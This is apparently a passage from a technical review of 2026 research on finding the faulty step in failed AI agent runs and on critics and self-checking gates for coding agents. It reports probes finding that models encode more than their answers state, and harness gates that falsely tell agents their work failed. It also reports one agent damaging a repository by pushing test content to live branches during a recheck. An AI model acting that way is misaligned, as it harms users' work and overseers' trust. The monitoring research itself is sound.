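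For comparison, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) scored rules for choosing the faulty step by a fixed position, regardless of what the log contains. The best such rule was to choose the first step in the short logs and the last step in the long ones.

| Method | Model | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
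| Fixed position | none | 16% | 12% |
| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgentScope | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 25.9% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Prompting | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The best methods now find the exact step in about half of the short logs and two-fifths of the long ones. In 2025, none of the three original methods beat the fixed-position rule on the long logs. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the long logs but the right step in only 36%, so agent accuracy still overstates how well an observer can find the step that went wrong.

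Small differences between the rows mean little. AgentScope's figures cover all the logs, while SOAP and the prompted models were tested on only about half of them. Opus 4.8 gave 11 correct answers out of 28 on the long logs, which is consistent with a true accuracy from 24% to 58%.

The table also shows that a strong model with a prompt does about as well as the special-purpose methods, which raises doubt about their value. Those methods ran on smaller or older models, so they may still improve a strong one, but showing this would require testing the same model with and without the method.

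### Checking each step against constraints

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with GPT-5. Its method uses many small checks instead of one broad question about what went wrong.

In AgentRx, a language model first writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' specifications and any written policy, and they apply to every run. Others depend on the task and what has happened so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and compared the total with the agent's claim.

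In AgentRx, a program checks constraints on structured data, such as counts or required fields, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. AgentRx records every violation with its step number and evidence. A judge then uses these violations, the trajectory and a checklist of questions about nine types of failure to identify the first failure from which the run did not recover. The judge can disregard a violation that the context explains.

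Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs that they had labelled by hand. The version announced in Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* had 115. The table compares GPT-5 judging alone with the best AgentRx setting for each set of runs.

| Runs | Number | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, cloud incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
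| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed set from two earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

AgentRx's headline result is a 75% average improvement over an adapted Who&When method. But compared with the same judge without AgentRx's additions, the gain was between 2 and 13 percentage points, which on Magentic-One amounts to fewer than two runs. On Flash, where a typical run has only three steps, the best setting used the checklist but no violations.

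The judge's accuracy also depends on how the constraints are written. On the mixed set, giving the judge the violations raised its accuracy to 61.5% when the model wrote the constraints step by step, seeing only the run up to that point. When the model wrote them all at once from the full trajectory, accuracy was 47.4%, lower than the judge achieved alone.

The judge alone cost $0.05 per run, while AgentRx cost $0.18 even in its cheaper, all-at-once version. Writing the constraints accounted for about four-fifths of that. The difference is trivial for a developer investigating a handful of failures, but it would add up for a company that diagnosed every failed run.

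The judge can also mistake a genuine violation for the cause of the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent had not downloaded a PDF but planned the rest of the task as if it had. AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the run at step 51, long after that mistake.

### Abstracting the agent's behaviour

AgentScope also uses narrow checks, but it first rewrites the log. For every step it records the purpose, action, reasoning, and signals such as missing information or an attempt to finish. It links the steps into a graph of their dependencies. A language model then looks for ten types of failure, such as repeating a step needlessly or choosing an action that contradicts the stated plan. AgentScope keeps every suspected failure until the end, when the model picks the one that best explains the bad outcome.

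To get more reliable labels, Bi and colleagues created a dataset called AgentErrata by taking successful runs and inserting a mistake that made each one fail. The cause of each of the 303 failures is therefore known. With GPT-5.1 and no access to the correct solution, AgentScope found the exact step that went wrong in 31.4% of the failures, compared with 3.3% for the all-at-once method and 1.3% for the step-by-step method. However, the inserted mistakes came from the same list of ten failure types that AgentScope checks for, which gives it an advantage it would not have on unfamiliar failures.

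On Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, AgentScope's advantage depended on the model. With GPT-4o, its step accuracy on the short logs was 28.6%, compared with 16.7% for the better of the two original methods. With GPT-5.1, it matched the step-by-step method on the short logs, at 25.4%, and did slightly worse on the long ones. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as submitting the wrong answer, instead of the labelled step where the chain began.

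The paper's highest figure, 77.8%, comes from treating any answer within three steps of the labeled step as correct. By that standard, always answering "step 5" on a ten-step log would be correct for seven of the ten possible labels. The simple all-at-once method with GPT-5.1 scored 79.4% by the same measure.

AgentScope took about 25 seconds on a four-step run and 750 seconds on a 120-step run, which needed 242 model calls. That is fast enough for debugging after a run but too slow for an observer that makes the agent wait.

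Filtering the log can help with less restructuring. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, which removes irrelevant detail from the log but keeps the record of which component called which. DuoTrace raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 percentage points.

### Learning from failures without step labels

Labelling the decisive faulty step in a run is slow, but a test or a final check can often detect automatically that the run failed. SOAP therefore learns from failed runs in which nobody has labelled that step.

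An open-weight model reads the runs, and SOAP extracts a vector v, a list of numbers from the model's activations, for each step. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary. SOAP therefore finds the main directions in which the vectors vary and selects a band of them that captures ordinary behaviour. A step that projects weakly onto this band gets a high error score:

S = 1 / (average squared projection of v onto the band + ε)

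where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The step with the highest score is often not the cause, because later steps inherit the mistake and may look even stranger, with failed tool calls and repeated retries. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. To correct for it, they pass part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps on which it depends:

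adjusted score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Bᵢ is an average of the later steps' scores, weighted by the model's attention to step i when it processes each of them, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the original mistake scores 0.5, the final step scores 0.9, and the steps that build on the mistake have a weighted average of 0.8. With γ = 0.6, the mistake's score rises to 0.98 (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8). The final step stays at 0.9 because nothing follows it, so SOAP now picks the mistake.

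This adjustment raised step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short Who&When logs but by only about one percentage point on the long logs, so the evidence for it comes mainly from short runs. SOAP as a whole did better than the strongest prompting method on the same Qwen model, which reached 39.7% on the short logs and 21.8% on the long ones.

SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the logs to choose the band, γ and other settings, and accuracy depends heavily on those choices. Before the adjustment, accuracy on the short logs fell from 39.2% to 12.7% when they used the directions of greatest variation instead of the chosen band.

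### Information that models encode but do not report

SOAP's success suggests that activations contain information about the faulty step that a model's written answer may leave out. Zheng and colleagues tested this on seven models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a probe on each model's activations to distinguish the labelled faulty step from the others. On a new log, they took the step with the highest score as the probe's answer.

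With the largest Qwen model, the best of three prompting methods found the faulty step in 14.3% of the short logs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. On the long logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The gaps were similar for the other small models.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the model's answer. Some attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, focus on the faulty step unusually often, while others strongly influence the step number the model writes. They took a vote among the first group and added the winning step to the signal of the second. This "grafting" raised the Qwen model's step accuracy to 30.2% on the short logs but only 10.7% on the long ones.

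Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold more information than their answers express. That may be true, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples that the prompted model never saw. The probe could have picked up the annotators' habits, such as which kinds of step they tend to blame, as well as real signs of error. The finding also comes from small models, and nobody has shown that the strongest models have the same gap. Zheng and colleagues argue that greater capability does not reliably improve prompted answers, but in their results the 2026 commercial models scored 25% to 39% on the long logs, while no small model exceeded 18% with any of the three prompting methods.

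### Evidence the agent did not have

Most of these methods analyse the agent's log more closely but add no new facts about the task. AgentRx uses tool specifications and, on τ-bench, the shop's policy, but the agent also had these. AgentScope rearranges the log. SOAP and the probes learn from other failed runs, which may help them recognise a typical mistake but cannot supply a missing document. In the refund example, any of them could identify step 3 only from the folder listing, which shows a newer file.

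Several studies tested the effect of also giving the observer the correct final answer. On the Who&When logs, this raised the original step-by-step method's score from 15.3% to 25.5% for short logs but lowered it from 8.8% to 7.0% for long ones. SOAP's accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 43.4% on the short logs and did not change on the long ones. Knowing the correct answer apparently does little to help an observer find where a long run went wrong.

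The logs can also omit some of what the agents saw. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes the input each agent received at every step. Zheng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that complete traces can make attribution substantially more accurate. Developers can usually record these inputs, and doing so may be an easier way to improve attribution than building a more elaborate judge.

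Every method also benefits from being told that the run failed, but a deployed observer often has to determine that first. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to judge customer-service runs, and it labeled 99% of them failures. Success depended on the final state of the database, and failed conversations could end as politely as successful ones. Their detector, which flags unusual activations, did better, but most of its alerts would still be false when failures are rare. If 5% of runs failed and the detector flagged 10% of the good ones, only a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

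### What the labels measure

An observer's score depends on the labels used to judge it, and experts often disagree about those labels. The Who&When annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. For TraceElephant, three annotators labelled the traces independently before discussing them. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed on every label after discussion, but another group might have settled on different ones.

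*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, allows for some of the uncertainty about which step went wrong by marking a range of steps around the critical one as acceptable answers. However, only one person labelled each case, after a language model had proposed where the error might be. If annotators tend to accept such proposals, the labels will favour observers that reason like that model.

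Many runs also have more than one error. In TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent traces, Naagarajan and Streif counted several errors in 81% of traces, with an average of four per trace. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore labels a set of contributing steps. If an agent repeats an unsuccessful search, every attempt after the first is labeled. Labeling a set fits some failures better, but it gives a developer less guidance on what to fix first.

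When a benchmark requires a single step, the correct answer depends on how the benchmark defines that step. Who&When generally marks the first mistake. AgentRx's labels mark the first failure from which the agent never recovers, and AgentScope looks for the step that best explains the outcome. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the labelled mistake did no lasting harm, because the coordinating agent switched to another tool and recovered. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the agent invented a file path. An observer that named the invented path would score zero on Who&When for this run.

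The formal definition contributes to this problem because it assumes that every action after the repair is correct. Taken literally, it counts even a harmless early slip as decisive, since the repaired run also avoids the later, fatal mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* allowed for differences in the chosen step when it compared its own annotations with the human labels on 88 Who&When runs. It looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, so it treated a step at or before the labelled one as compatible and only a later step as a real disagreement.

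Naagarajan and Streif avoided human judgement by replaying runs. They took τ-bench tasks, whose correct sequence of database changes is known, and looked for the agent's earliest action after which that sequence could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable, for example by transferring the customer to a human.

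Some failures were labelled at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs, and it beat every method the researchers tested on them. On failures with a decisive step that replay could verify, rules that always pick the same position did little better than chance. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the labelling rule to a Mistral judge, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. The judge had interpreted many of the runs correctly but had been using a different rule to pick the step.

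The proportion of failures with a verifiable step was 2% for a small Llama agent on retail tasks and 87% for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of a newer version of the benchmark. For an agent that mostly gives up too early, noticing that the work is unfinished matters more than finding the exact step. An observer at the completion gate could notice this while the agent can still continue.

### Testing a diagnosis on new tasks

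Because the labels are so uncertain, it would be useful to test a diagnosis without them. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this by predicting when the agent will make the same mistake again.

ProbeAgent starts with a failed run, the agent's task and the feedback from an automatic checker. A language model writes an explanation with four parts: what the agent did wrong or omitted, when it happened, what condition triggered it, and what the agent should have done. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet correctly but stops without saving the required report. The explanation might be that the agent tends to stop once it has the result, even when the task also requires a file.

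ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the subject, data or file format. In this example, a sibling might ask for a database query and a saved file in another format. Before a task is used, a reference solution must pass it, doing nothing must fail it, and a separate reviewing agent checks it for faults such as missing instructions or shortcuts. The reviewer rejected 638 candidate tasks that had passed the automatic checks, so generating valid tests is a large part of the work.

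The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model decides whether the error has recurred. If it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings, ProbeAgent classifies it as a pattern in the agent's behaviour. If it recurs in none, ProbeAgent classifies it as specific to the original task. The search produced 239 explanations and tested 119 of them before its budget ran out:

| Result | Explanations |
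|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Too few siblings to decide | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough sibling tasks failed to predict a single recurrence. The test was fairly generous, since the agent could attempt each sibling task several times and an explanation needed only one recurrence to pass. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do next, and a developer who rewrote the agent's instructions after each diagnosis would often be fixing a problem that rarely occurs.

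A prediction can fail even if the diagnosis was right, because the agent's mistake may have been rare or the sibling may have lost the feature that triggered it. A successful prediction doesn't prove that the error caused the original failure, since an agent can have a bad habit that was harmless in that run. ProbeAgent has far more evidence than the agent did, including the checker's feedback and a set of new runs, but it does not apply the proposed correction and repeat the original task, so a diagnosis that passes may still not identify a repair that would have made the original run succeed.

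## Seventeen ways of checking a coding agent's work, compared

A developer who mainly wants better output may only need to find the defect in the finished work and have the agent repair it before delivery, without knowing exactly which step went wrong. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang and colleagues at Cornell University and Alibaba, October 2026) compares 17 ways of doing this. The agent checks its own work in 13 of them, and a separate critic checks it in the other four.

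They tested seven coding models as agents: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. Each model was to attempt every task three times under each design, and three times with no added checking as a baseline. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

### Asking the agent to check itself

Left alone, the agents seldom checked as they went. On Terminal-Bench, they ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their editing turns before editing again or finishing. The 13 designs without a critic try to change this at three points in the run:

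- *Initial instructions (two designs).* The prompt tells the agent to run its finished work the way a user would and read the output.
- *Reminders (three designs).* The harness repeats this advice during the run, after edits or every few turns, up to four times.
- *Self-checking gates (eight designs).* When the agent tries to finish, the harness sends it back to its work. Some gates ask it to reread its changes or run them. Three "rejection" gates tell the agent that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no such check has taken place.

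Two of the gates can also act early, once the agent has used 80% of its time, so that some is left for repairs.

### How the critic works

The critic in every trial is Qwen3.7-Plus, which is cheaper than most of the agents. It starts in a fresh context when the agent delivers its work. It receives the task, the agent's changes and a command line in the live sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent worked.

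The prompt gives the critic three steps. The critic first lists the task's requirements and weights each from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (core). It then tests each requirement by running the real product, and works out the expected answer independently instead of reusing the agent's method. Finally, it gives a verdict, and may approve the work only if a test it ran shows that the requirements hold. It can't change the agent's work, but it may write temporary test files in a separate folder.

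If the critic objects, the harness sends the agent a list of unmet requirements with the evidence for each. The agent revises its work, and the harness accepts the revision without another review, so the critic can delay a bad result but can't block it.

Zhang and colleagues created the four critic designs by varying what the critic saw and what guided its checks. Each critic saw either the changes alone or the changes plus the agent's full trajectory. A "task-first" critic builds its checklist from the task's requirements, while a "claim-guided" critic also looks for places where the agent assumed something or declared success, and tries to prove each claim false.

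### Accuracy and cost

Without added checking, the agents solved on average 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table gives the average change in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the baseline. The cost includes the agent, the critic and any revisions.

| Design | Terminal-Bench: change | Cost | SWE-bench: change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× |
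| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× |
| Early gate asking for a recheck | +4.8 | 1.13× | +4.1 | 1.20× |
| Rejection gates | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

The four remaining gates prompted the agent to reread, run or recheck its work when it tried to finish. They raised scores by at most 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 points on SWE-bench.

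On Terminal-Bench, the best critic design beat the best self-checking gate by 3.5 points and cost much less. On SWE-bench the two were almost level in accuracy (+6.6 and +6.2), so the critic's advantage there is its lower cost. A false rejection makes the expensive agent search for a fault without telling it where to look. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps after a rejection, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect their changes. The critic searches for faults at a lower cost and gives the agent something specific to fix.

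Extra self-checking can also damage good work. Kimi-K2.7-Code had set up a server that published two branches of a code repository. When a gate prompted it to recheck, it pushed test content to both branches, left it there and failed the task.

Whether the critic costs less per token than the agent it reviews depends on the agent. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $1.79 and $5.37 for the two Qwen agents. DeepSeek V4-Flash costs $0.15 and $0.30, less than the critic. V4-Flash also gained least from review, with an average of 3.0 points on Terminal-Bench and nothing on SWE-bench. The cost figures leave out the time spent waiting for the review, which also affects whether a critic is worth using.

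### A defect found and repaired

The regex-log task is to write a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) that picks out dates from log lines containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date. It tested the pattern, found no problem and declared the task finished.

A task-first critic that had seen only the changes then tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. The critic reported that seven of its eight checks had passed and attributed the failure to the order of the date and the address. The agent's first repair didn't work, but after some debugging it saved a new pattern that passed the benchmark's tests. In the baseline run, the same model made the same assumption, passed all 39 of its own tests and failed the task.

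This is a clear example of a critic finding an error that the agent's tests had missed. However, MiniMax-M2.5 also found the error in another run without a critic. An early rejection gate reported that the task was incomplete but did not identify the error. The agent then ran 26 more tests, all of which passed, before exposing the error by trying a line with the date first.

### A defect found too late

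In the cancel-async-tasks task, the agent has to write a Python function that runs several jobs at once, up to a limit. If the user cancels, jobs that have started must still finish their cleanup code. GLM-5.2's own test showed that no cleanup had run. The model correctly treated this as a real fault, changed the code and submitted it for review.

The critic confirmed that the limit on simultaneous jobs worked. It then cancelled two running jobs and found that both started their cleanup code but neither finished it. The diagnosis was correct and specific, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished a repair, and the work failed the benchmark's cancellation test.

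The critic had confirmed a problem that the agent had already identified but didn't have time to fix. A longer time limit might have changed the outcome. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since adopted a flat eight-hour limit, and the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time.

### Blinded ratings of visual work

Automatic tests can't easily judge whether a game is playable or a poster looks good, so Zhang and colleagues built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as a tower-defence game, a spreadsheet and a 3D lamp configurator. Raters from a company data team compared pairs of products made by the same model for the same task. One product came from the baseline and the other from a checking design. The interface hid which was which and randomised their sides. Raters followed a checklist for each task. For a brick-breaking game, they moved the paddle, cleared some bricks and let the ball drop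 on purpose.

Net preference is the share of comparisons that a design won minus the share it lost. It was −3.2 points for both the initial instruction and the reminder that the raters assessed, and +2.7 for an early gate that prompted the agent to recheck its work. The four critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8. The highest-scoring critic received only the changes and had to look at the rendered product.

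Much of this advantage comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max. Its net preferences with the critic designs were +71 to +92, so raters almost always preferred the reviewed version. The right-hand column averages the other six models.

| Design | All seven models | Without Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Early gate asking for a recheck | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Critic, trajectory | +13.2 | +3.6 |
| Critic, trajectory, must look at the product | +21.6 | +9.8 |
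| Critic, changes | +21.2 | +11.0 |
| Critic, changes, must look at the product | +23.8 | +12.7 |

A critic that sees only the changes still clearly beats the gate, but by about 10 points instead of 20. Preferences for Qwen3.8-Max stayed close to zero under the designs without a critic, perhaps because it repeated a mistake that it couldn't notice itself. A difference in how its runs were set up could also explain the large gap.

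### More rounds and more critics

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more reviewing helps, using the claim-guided critic that sees only the changes. In one version, the critic reviews the revised work with its earlier checklist and feedback. In the other, several copies of the critic review the same work in separate contexts, and the agent receives all their objections together. A single objection is enough to send the work back.

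| Review on Terminal-Bench | Accuracy | Total cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

A second round added about three points on average, and going from two rounds to four added only half a point. The second round's effect varied between models, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

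Four critics were nearly as accurate as four rounds and cost 19% less. The critics cost about $0.14 per trial either way, so the saving came from the agent, which could address all the objections in one revision.

Adding copies of one model helps, even though they should share most of their blind spots, because each copy can choose different tests to run and only one test has to catch a defect. The accuracy figures show only the net effect of useful revisions and those prompted by false rejections.

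### How large the real gain might be

The samples are small. Zhang and colleagues chose 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and started from 30 SWE-bench tasks. The published changes on SWE-bench are multiples of about 1.15 points. That corresponds to one trial in 87, or 29 tasks attempted three times, so one more success raises a model's score by more than a point.

Even identical runs of an agent give different scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and a typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If Zhang and colleagues' trials vary in a similar way, the standard deviation of an average gain across seven models would be roughly

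1.5 × √(500/87) × √2 / √7 ≈ 1.9 points

The first square root adjusts for the smaller number of trials, √2 accounts for random variation in both the baseline and the design, and √7 reflects averaging over the models. The result is probably an underestimate, because tasks that an agent solves only sometimes add more noise than tasks it always solves or always fails.

By this estimate, a gain needs to be about four points to be distinguishable from chance. All four critic designs reach that threshold on Terminal-Bench, and three of the four do on SWE-bench. But the designs differ from one another by at most 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.7 on SWE-bench, too little to say which is best. The baselines also affect the ranking. Zhang and colleagues used a Terminal-Bench baseline of 56.8%, not 55.1%, for the claim-guided critic that received only changes. Against the lower baseline, its gain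 would be 7.6 points instead of 5.9.

Showing the critic the trajectory calls for the same caution. On Terminal-Bench, it raised scores by about 2.5 points for both kinds of critic. On SWE-bench, it raised the claim-guided critic's score by 1.0 point but lowered the task-first critic's by 2.7, and on VisualBench it worsened the results in both comparisons. It also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing only the task and the changes, which seems sensible when the trajectory adds cost without a consistent benefit. A critic that can run the product may have little need for a record of how the agent made it.

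### Selected tasks and full benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks based on how models performed, not at random. For Terminal-Bench, they ran a pilot with four of the seven models and picked roughly equal numbers of tasks that those models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. For SWE-bench, they adjusted the set after seeing baseline results so that it included tasks with room for improvement. This is a reasonable way to reveal differences between designs, but it probably makes the gains larger than they would be on the full benchmarks.

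The gain was much smaller when GPT-5.5 made a second pass over its own patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026). It repaired eight patches and broke two, raising the number of solved tasks from 407 to 413, or 1.2 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the model was reviewing its own work and was told not to run tests. It still suggests that little is left to gain when an agent already solves 81% of the tasks.

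The strongest agents have even less room to improve on Terminal-Bench. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on all 89 tasks of the version that Zhang and colleagues drew their tasks from. A perfect critic could add at most 12.6 points there, compared with almost 45 for the seven agents on the selected tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Many of the tests reject correct solutions. A critic that rightly approves such a solution gets no credit, so the benchmark may understate what a critic can do. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the tasks or their solutions from memory, and a model that remembers a fix needs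 less help from a critic.

Differences in computing resources can affect scores as much as the critic does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that giving the sandbox more resources raised one Claude model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by 6 points. Zhang and colleagues used the same sandbox service for every design, so resource differences should not have favoured the critic. But a developer whose agent keeps running out of memory might gain as much from a larger machine as from a critic.

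### Variation between the agents

The critic's effect differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. On Terminal-Bench, the critic raised accuracy in 24 of the 28 combinations of agent and critic design and lowered it in one. On SWE-bench, it raised accuracy in 21 and lowered it in four.

Kimi-K2.7-Code strongly affects the SWE-bench average because it gained 14 to 21 points from the critic but at most 6 from any other design. Without Kimi, the critic's average gains fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, while the early rejection gate's average gain is 6.7. So falsely telling the other six agents that their work had failed improved their average accuracy more than a real review did, though at about one and a half times the baseline cost.

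MiniMax-M2.5 improved on SWE-bench under all 17 designs. A reminder after each edit raised its accuracy by 14.9 points, slightly more than the best critic design did (13.8). For an agent like this, a developer should try the reminder before building a critic.

### Did the Qwen agents gain less?

If models from the same family share blind spots, a Qwen critic should help the two Qwen agents less than it helps the other five agents. The table averages the published changes separately for the four designs with a critic and the 13 without one.

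| Benchmark | Agents | Average gain with the critic | Average gain without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Two Qwen agents | +12.6 | +9.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Five others | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| SWE-bench | Two Qwen agents | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| SWE-bench | Five others | +6.5 | +3.3 |

The Qwen agents gained more than the others from the critic on Terminal-Bench and less on SWE-bench, so the results show no consistent sign of a family penalty. On Terminal-Bench, both Qwen agents also improved under every design without a critic. They may respond well to any kind of checking, or their baseline scores may have been low by chance, which would make all 17 designs look better.

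Subtracting the gain without a critic removes much of this effect. With that gain subtracted, the critic added about 3 points on Terminal-Bench for the Qwen agents and 4 for the others, and about 3 points on SWE-bench for both groups. There may be a small family penalty, but the results are too noisy to detect it with only two agents.

A critic that runs the product may also catch errors that its own model family tends to make. Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that both produced identical files, and its own comparisons found no difference. The Qwen critic tried a payment larger than the customer's balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version left out, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the difference, fixed it and passed. The critic could compare the two programs' output, so it didn't need different training to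 see the error.

The experiment can't separate the effect of using a second model from the effect of better instructions. The critic had a fresh context, a model that none of the agents used and a long prompt calling for a checklist and a test for each requirement, while the self-checking agents received at most a short paragraph of instructions. No design gave an agent the critic's full instructions, and none used the agent's own model as the critic. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would need to change the reviewer's context or model while keeping everything else the same.

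## Experiments that vary the reviewer's context and model

Several experiments from 2026 were designed to measure separately how much a fresh context and a different model improve a review. The distinction matters to developers because a fresh context takes almost no work to set up, while a different model has to be chosen, tested and maintained.

Doubts about self-review go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which found that asking a model to reconsider its answer without outside feedback did not improve its reasoning and often made it worse. That result describes older models better than current ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes later methods that use reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. Many models also check their work as they go. *When Does Verification Pay Off?*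 found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### The same work inside and outside the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The model gave its rating either in the conversation where it had written the patch or in a fresh context where the user supplied the patch. In the fresh context, the model rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed them 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the rating came as a follow-up question in the original conversation, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Compared with the fresh context, ratings rose mainly for failing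 patches.

Telling the model in a fresh context that it had written the code barely changed its ratings. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, so a developer can remove it by starting a new conversation. The 99% may not hold elsewhere, though, because the judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* accepted many failed patches even when they worked from a fresh context.

An older experiment suggests that a new conversation may reveal only a few of a model's natural mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

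blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so these models could often correct the error without a new conversation. But Tsui had inserted those errors. When the user's message contained mistakes that the models had made naturally and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

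### A fresh session or just another look?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session helps a model find errors in longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, such as a working-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews in all.

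| Condition | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Repeated self-review | The conversation and its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Cross-Context Review | The work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

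Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors it found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

Comparing one self-review with two shows the effect of repetition, because both take place in the original conversation. Comparing one self-review with Cross-Context Review shows the effect of a fresh session, although the fresh reviewer also loses the original request. Another condition restored the request, but this did not raise the score here.

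The only advantage of Cross-Context Review that held up across the three runs was over repeated self-review, which it beat by 6.9 points (p = 0.004). However, a single self-review also beat two in the same conversation by 5.4 points. A fresh session beat a single self-review by only 1.5 points, a difference well within chance (p = 0.26). Most of the 6.9-point gap could therefore come from the harm done by repetition rather than the benefit of a fresh context.

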